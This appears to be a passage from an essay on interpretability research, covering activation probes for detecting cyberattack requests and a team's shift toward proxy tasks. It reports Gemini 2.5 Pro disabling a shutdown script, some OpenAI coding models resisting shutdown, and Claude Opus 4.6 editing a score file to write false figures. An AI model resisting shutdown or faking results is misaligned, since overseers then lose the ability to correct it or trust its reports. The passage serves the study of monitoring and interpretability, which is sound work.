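DeepMind's clearest practical result is a set of probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Probes that work on short prompts often fail on long ones, and one reason is that averaging can hide a few high scores. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and a positive score means danger. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.994, so a probe that averages the scores will let the prompt through, while one that takes the highest score will catch it. Kramár and colleagues built probes along these lines and made fewer errors than with a full language model as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8 percent of cases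 to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the probes do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts. The probes are also an odd test of the team's new approach, because the team's announcement distinguished that approach from applied work such as monitoring for near-term misuse, where the task is the goal and not a proxy. The probes show that people who know how to work with a model's internals can be useful, but they provide little evidence about whether success on proxy tasks carries over to future systems.

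The team's investigations of suspicious behavior are closer to its stated aim. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even then, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

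The team had also said that studying models that reason in strings of numbers was better left until later, but it took up the problem once it had a real example. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar could list a study of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that passes such numbers between the steps of writing an answer.

Curiosity-driven research also did well in 2026. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) began with an analogy from neuroscience, that people can put some of their thoughts into words but don't notice most of their brain's activity. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They could then read off which words were active at any moment, even if the model never wrote them.

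To check that these patterns affected the model's answers, the researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, and when they replaced it with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The method also had practical uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was assigned, the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures. But the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so they give only a partial understanding, which the DeepMind team thinks is enough.

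### What an earlier list might have changed

Suppose the DeepMind team had listed its assumptions about autoencoders at the end of 2023. The list might have looked like this:

1. People can break activations down into parts they understand.
2. A better score for rebuilding activations means better parts.
3. Understandable parts will do better than simple methods on tasks people care about.

The third item isn't a guess made with hindsight, because the team did predict that autoencoders would produce more robust classifiers, and says it would "certainly have predicted" that they would make models easier to steer. It could have tested either prediction on a small scale, probably within weeks. The work on scores took months and depended on the same assumption, so Steinhardt's advice would have been to run the test first. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.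 This case therefore fits fairly well with the suspicion that research groups lose time to beliefs they never examine.

But a bad result in early 2024 would have been hard to interpret. The team could reasonably have blamed its autoencoders, which were still crude, much as chemists blamed impurities for the atomic weight of chlorine. The team also may not have needed a list to learn that people had doubts. One commenter on the announcement had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of open problems because of such doubts, and calls the outcome entirely foreseeable. The failure of its own predictions persuaded the team, while other people's skepticism seems not to have. A list would have helped only if it had led the team to those predictions sooner.

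The team also could not have written its new goal in 2023, because part of its reason for changing direction was that models had only recently begun to do things worth studying, such as recognizing when they are being tested. If the team had listed its beliefs earlier, it might have stopped its old work a few months sooner, but it would still have had to find something else to work on.

It might also have hurt the team's research. If a failed test of the third assumption had led the team to abandon autoencoders altogether, it could have missed their strength in finding unknown concepts, because the test was about known ones. The team avoided this by moving most of its effort elsewhere while continuing some work on autoencoders. As late as December 2025, it released a new set for other researchers to use.

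People who fear that listing assumptions makes research rigid can find some support in the team's two-week limit, which could have ended the work that led to *The Assistant Axis*. But the limit is a rule about when to stop, and a group could adopt either the limit or the list without the other. The team published its list of premises after it had changed course, and there is no sign that the list has constrained its work since.

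This case most supports the view that planning methods should be rebuilt around learning, since the team developed something like a learning loop on its own. But the evidence that the loop works comes mostly from the team's own account, and Lindsey's group did well with fewer rules. A fairer comparison would count the projects each group dropped as well as those it published, and measure how long people worked on the dropped projects before stopping.
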